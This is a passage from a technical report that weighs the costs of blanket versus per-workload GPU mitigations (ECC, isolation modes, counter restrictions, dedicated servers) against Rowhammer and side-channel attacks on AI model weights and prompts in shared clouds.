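| Random layer versions on an Edge TPU | Weights, against electromagnetic measurement | Off | Program | 2.6 to 5.1 times the running time | Kurian and colleagues |
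| Confidential mode | Weights and prompts, against the host's operator | Off | Virtual machine and GPU | About 10–20% more latency | Earlier estimates cited by Jain and colleagues |
| Separate migration counters for MIG partitions | Signs of a neighbour's activity | Only proposed | Chip | – | – |
| Exclusive use of a machine | Everything another tenant could reach or observe there | Off | Fleet | – | – |

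The best figures for a GPU are for ECC. *GPUHammer* tested it with MLPerf Inference, a standard set of AI benchmarks, and a collection of NVIDIA sample programs, and found that it reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12%. A language model that writes one reply at a time would probably be near the upper end of that range, because it reads all its weights for every token and its speed is limited by memory bandwidth.

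Besides slowing the GPU, ECC reduces its usable memory. It leaves an A6000 with 45 of its 48 gigabytes, so a model with 23 billion 16-bit weights, which takes up 46 gigabytes, would need a second card.

AMD's isolation mode has the most important gap in the table. The slowdown varies so much between jobs that an operator would have to test the mode on their own jobs before deciding where to use it.

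### Whose side the remedy acts on

A company can protect its own job only if the leak comes from something it controls. For example, it can clear local memory at the end of its own kernels or mask its own arithmetic. These protections work even if other tenants are hostile and the operator does nothing. They also slow only the job that uses them, so they are well suited to per-workload mitigation.

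A mitigation on the victim's side can still reach many people by default, for example if the developers of a popular software library build it in.

A limit on access to counters has to apply to the attacker, so the victim can't impose it. The same is true for the counter of memory errors corrected by ECC. Lin and colleagues point out that any user can read this counter and that an attacker can use it to find out which bits flip. Administrators need it to notice an attack, but closing it to ordinary users might slow the attacker down. Only the operator could do that, and would have to do it for every session on the machine.

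Monitoring has the same problem. Researchers have proposed using a GPU's performance counters to detect a spy competing for its caches. Nazaraliyev and colleagues note that MIG gives each partition its own performance counters, so a tenant watching its own counters would probably miss an attacker in another partition. They suggest monitoring from the host, which can observe all the partitions.

ECC and serialised execution apply to a whole GPU, or to a whole partition in the case of AMD's mode. An operator cannot turn on ECC for only one tenant's weights on a shared card. To protect only some jobs, the operator has to run them on protected GPUs, which requires a scheduler that tracks which jobs are sensitive.

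Even without ECC, changes to memory management could make Rowhammer attacks harder. *GPUHammer* suggests delaying the reuse of freed memory or allocating it in random order, so that an attacker cannot easily steer a victim's weights onto a vulnerable bit. This might use more memory, and it would not prevent the bit flips themselves.

### A cost model

Suppose that a fleet has *N* GPUs and that a remedy lengthens every job's running time by a share *c*. A blanket mitigation then requires this many extra GPUs for the same work:

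*N* × *c*

If only a share *p* of the work needs protection, a per-workload mitigation costs

*N* × *p* × *c* + *S* + *E*

*S* is the number of GPUs that sit idle because keeping the jobs apart bars waiting jobs from using them. *E* is the expected loss from mislabeled jobs, converted into the number of GPUs that the same money would pay for. Per-workload mitigation is cheaper when *S* + *E* is less than *N* × (1 − *p*) × *c*.

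On a fleet of 1,000 GPUs, a mitigation with 10% overhead uses the capacity of 100 GPUs if it protects all the work, and 20 if it protects only a fifth. Per-workload mitigation is therefore better as long as the combined loss from stranded capacity and labelling errors is less than the equivalent of 80 GPUs. The fleet size and protected share are illustrative, and the next table keeps both fixed while varying the overhead.

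| Extra running time | Example | Blanket cost | Cost of protecting a fifth | Margin for *S* + *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Reading the whole decode table for every token | 2 GPUs | 0.4 GPUs | 1.6 GPUs |
| 3% | ECC, lowest measurement | 30 GPUs | 6 GPUs | 24 GPUs |
| 10% | ECC, highest measurement | 100 GPUs | 20 GPUs | 80 GPUs |
| 200% | Isolation mode with three small processes per GPU, upper limit | 2,000 GPUs | 400 GPUs | 1,600 GPUs |

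If the mitigation's overhead is 0.2%, sorting jobs by whether they need protection makes no sense, because even one engineer to maintain the labels would probably cost more than the 1.6 GPUs lost to protecting everything. Hardly any operator would protect every job if the overhead were 200%.

The remedy often slows some jobs more than others, but the formula applies the same slowdown to all of them. Isolation mode, for example, barely slows a large model that has a GPU to itself. If the sensitive fifth of the fleet consists of such models, protecting it requires almost no extra GPUs. Turning on the mode for the other 800 GPUs could require 1,600 more if those 800 run small processes. An operator should therefore estimate the overhead separately for the sensitive jobs and for the rest.

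### How much capacity separation strands

Stranded capacity depends mainly on whether other jobs may use the protected machines. Suppose the sensitive fifth is 40 jobs from different customers, each job needs five GPUs, and every server has eight. If the mitigation is to stop customers from sharing a server, each job needs its own, and 120 GPUs sit idle. That is more than the margin of 80, so a blanket mitigation with a 10% overhead would take up less capacity.

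With ECC, the jobs can share servers because the protection does not depend on which other jobs run on them. The 40 jobs need 220 GPUs, including the overhead. An operator who protects 250 to have spare capacity on busy days can let ordinary jobs use the other 30. Those jobs run 10% longer, so the operator loses the capacity of about three GPUs instead of 30.

If ordinary jobs can run on protected cards, the model weights there are only as safe as the mitigation. An attacker can submit an ordinary job and wait for it to be assigned to a protected card. GPUThor showed that ECC would not always stop such an attacker.

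### What a wrong label costs

Labelling an ordinary job as sensitive wastes little capacity. If the operator mistakenly protects another 50 GPUs' worth of work, a 10% overhead uses the capacity of five GPUs.

A sensitive job labelled as ordinary can cost far more. At an assumed $20,000 per GPU per year, including power and space, the margin of 80 GPUs is worth $1.6 million a year. If one mislabelled job holds a model worth $100 million, a 1.6% annual chance of theft cancels that margin, even if separating the jobs leaves no GPUs idle. That 1.6% includes only thefts that the mitigation would have prevented. If a thief could copy the weights from a disk anyway, ECC wouldn't prevent the theft.

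The chance of a theft and the damage it would do are both very hard to estimate. The loss may be smaller than the cost of training, because the owner still has a working model, or larger, because what the thief does with the model can harm other people. RAND, an American research institute, warns in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* that stolen weights give an attacker a nearly unrestrained ability to abuse the model.

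The person who labels a job also may not be the one harmed by a leak. If a cloud company charges extra for protected GPUs, a customer saves money by labeling a job as ordinary. The risk is the customer's own if the job contains only their weights, but if it contains other people's prompts, those people bear much of the risk without having any say.

### On by default or off by default

The best argument for a blanket default is that it protects people who never read security bulletins. In July 2025, TechSpot advised professional users to strongly consider turning on ECC. That advice helps only people who follow news about graphics cards and can change the setting, which some cloud customers cannot do.

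Defaults also spare administrators decisions that few of them can make well. AMD's *X86 Attack Vector Controls* (2024), a set of slides for a Linux conference, explains that the Linux kernel dealt with about 15 speculation flaws and that few people understood them or knew when to worry. With the newer controls, administrators only have to specify how a machine is used, and a good default means most of them don't have to do even that.

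Exemptions can also become outdated. Lin and colleagues explain that in 2025, people who did not share their GPU, or did not run AI models on it, had some reason to leave ECC off, because the only known attack damaged another user's model. GPUBreach then exposed these people too, without any change on their machines to warn them.

Turning on ECC only for sensitive jobs can help an attacker choose a target. A tenant can tell from the available memory whether ECC is on, and if it is, can guess that valuable data may be nearby. Turning it on for every card removes this clue.

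One argument for applying mitigations selectively is that people switch off protection that slows them down. *GPUHammer* attributes ECC being off by default on cards like the A6000 to its overhead. Partly for the same reason, Canonical removed the Spectre protections in Intel's GPU software for all users of the package. Protections applied to only a few machines might have met less opposition and lasted longer where they were needed.

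Whether a default or an optional protection covers more operators with sensitive jobs depends on how many would turn the default off and how many would turn the option on. If 30 of 100 such operators turned off a default, 70 would remain protected, so an optional protection would do better only if at least 71 learned about it and turned it on. The cases in this field include administrators who opened NVIDIA's counters to everyone and cloud companies that left ECC off, but these anecdotes cannot show which behavior is more common.

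Leaving a mitigation on by default, with narrow exemptions, avoids part of the dilemma. Linux's attack vector controls let an administrator turn off protection at one boundary and keep the rest. AMD could do something similar with isolation mode if the driver made processes take turns only when they belong to different tenants. A single tenant's processes could still run side by side, and AMD could leave the mode on for everyone. The driver would need a reliable way to tell tenants apart, which may be difficult if all their containers run under the same account. The extra checks might also cause delays, and AMD has announced no such plan.

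### Dedicated hardware

An operator can also give sensitive jobs their own machines. The jobs then run at full speed, but the operator pays for the machines even when they are idle. The following table shows the cost of 200 GPUs' worth of sensitive work at different levels of use.

| Share of time in use | GPUs needed | Extra GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 211 | 11 |
| 91% | 220 | 20 |
| 80% | 250 | 50 |
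| 67% | 300 | 100 |
| 50% | 400 | 200 |

Dedicated machines are cheaper than a 10% overhead on the same jobs if their utilization is above 91%, and cheaper than a 10% overhead on the whole fleet of 1,000 if it is above 67%. A long training run that keeps its servers busy day and night is well above both thresholds. A small company whose model answers questions only during office hours would be below both, unless it could return the machines every evening.

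The main advantage of dedicated machines is that they also protect against tenant attacks that nobody has published yet. When GPUThor appeared, operators who relied on ECC had to reconsider their defenses, but those who had already separated their tenants did not need to change anything to keep them from attacking each other. Operators of a large shared cloud cannot rely on chance to keep attackers and victims on different machines, because earlier research cited by Nazaraliyev and colleagues shows that attackers have practical methods of getting onto the same machine as a victim.

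Dedicating a whole server to one tenant is safest, because tenants with separate GPUs in the same server can still observe each other. A dedicated server does not protect a company from its own plug-ins or from an operator who taps the memory bus. The company has to run untrusted plug-ins on a different machine, and if it distrusts the operator, it has to own the building or find an operator it trusts.

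### Guidance on protecting weights

According to OSG (2026), NVIDIA's August 2026 notice on GPUThor recommends ECC on every GPU that supports it and data-centre products for users who need higher assurance. The first is a blanket measure, and the second is a selective one that moves sensitive work to a form of dedicated hardware. NVIDIA also tells operators to review how tenants share GPUs and to watch for corrected and uncorrected errors, unexpected resets and replaced memory rows.

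OSG cannot carry out this advice with a single decision for its whole pool, because many institutions contribute the machines and the selection changes over time. It therefore asks each institution to list its own GPUs and their memory types. OSG also advises starting with shared machines, which makes sense even if every machine eventually gets the same settings, because the riskiest machines get them first.

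RAND's report is written for developers of the most advanced models. It defines five security levels for increasingly well-resourced attackers. The highest is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level in the United States and puts hardware security first among its key needs. A developer preparing for such an attacker is very unlikely to leave ECC off to save 10%.

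Selection can work when a company can identify which machines need protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which a company can centralise on secured servers, with the know-how behind AI systems, which is spread over code, documents and people's heads. A company knows which files contain its weights and which machines load them, so it can label those machines with few mistakes.

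Per-workload protection suits weights well while a model is in training or serves only a few customers. It helps less once the model is popular, because every server that answers questions needs a copy of the weights. Suppose 90% of a company's 1,000 GPUs hold secret weights and protection has a 10% overhead. Protecting only those GPUs takes up the capacity of 90 GPUs, and protecting all of them takes up 100. Stranded capacity and mistakes would quickly use up the ten GPUs saved, so the company might as well protect them all. A cloud company whose customers mostly run public models needs to protect a much smaller share of its GPUs, so it gains more from protecting them selectively.

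Prompts and activations are harder to label as sensitive than weights. A user can paste a medical record into any chat window, including one for a free model with public weights, and the operator learns that the text is sensitive only after it arrives, if at all. To protect prompts with per-workload mitigation, the operator would have to treat every server that accepts text from the public as sensitive. Only jobs such as benchmarks or training on public data could then run without the mitigations.
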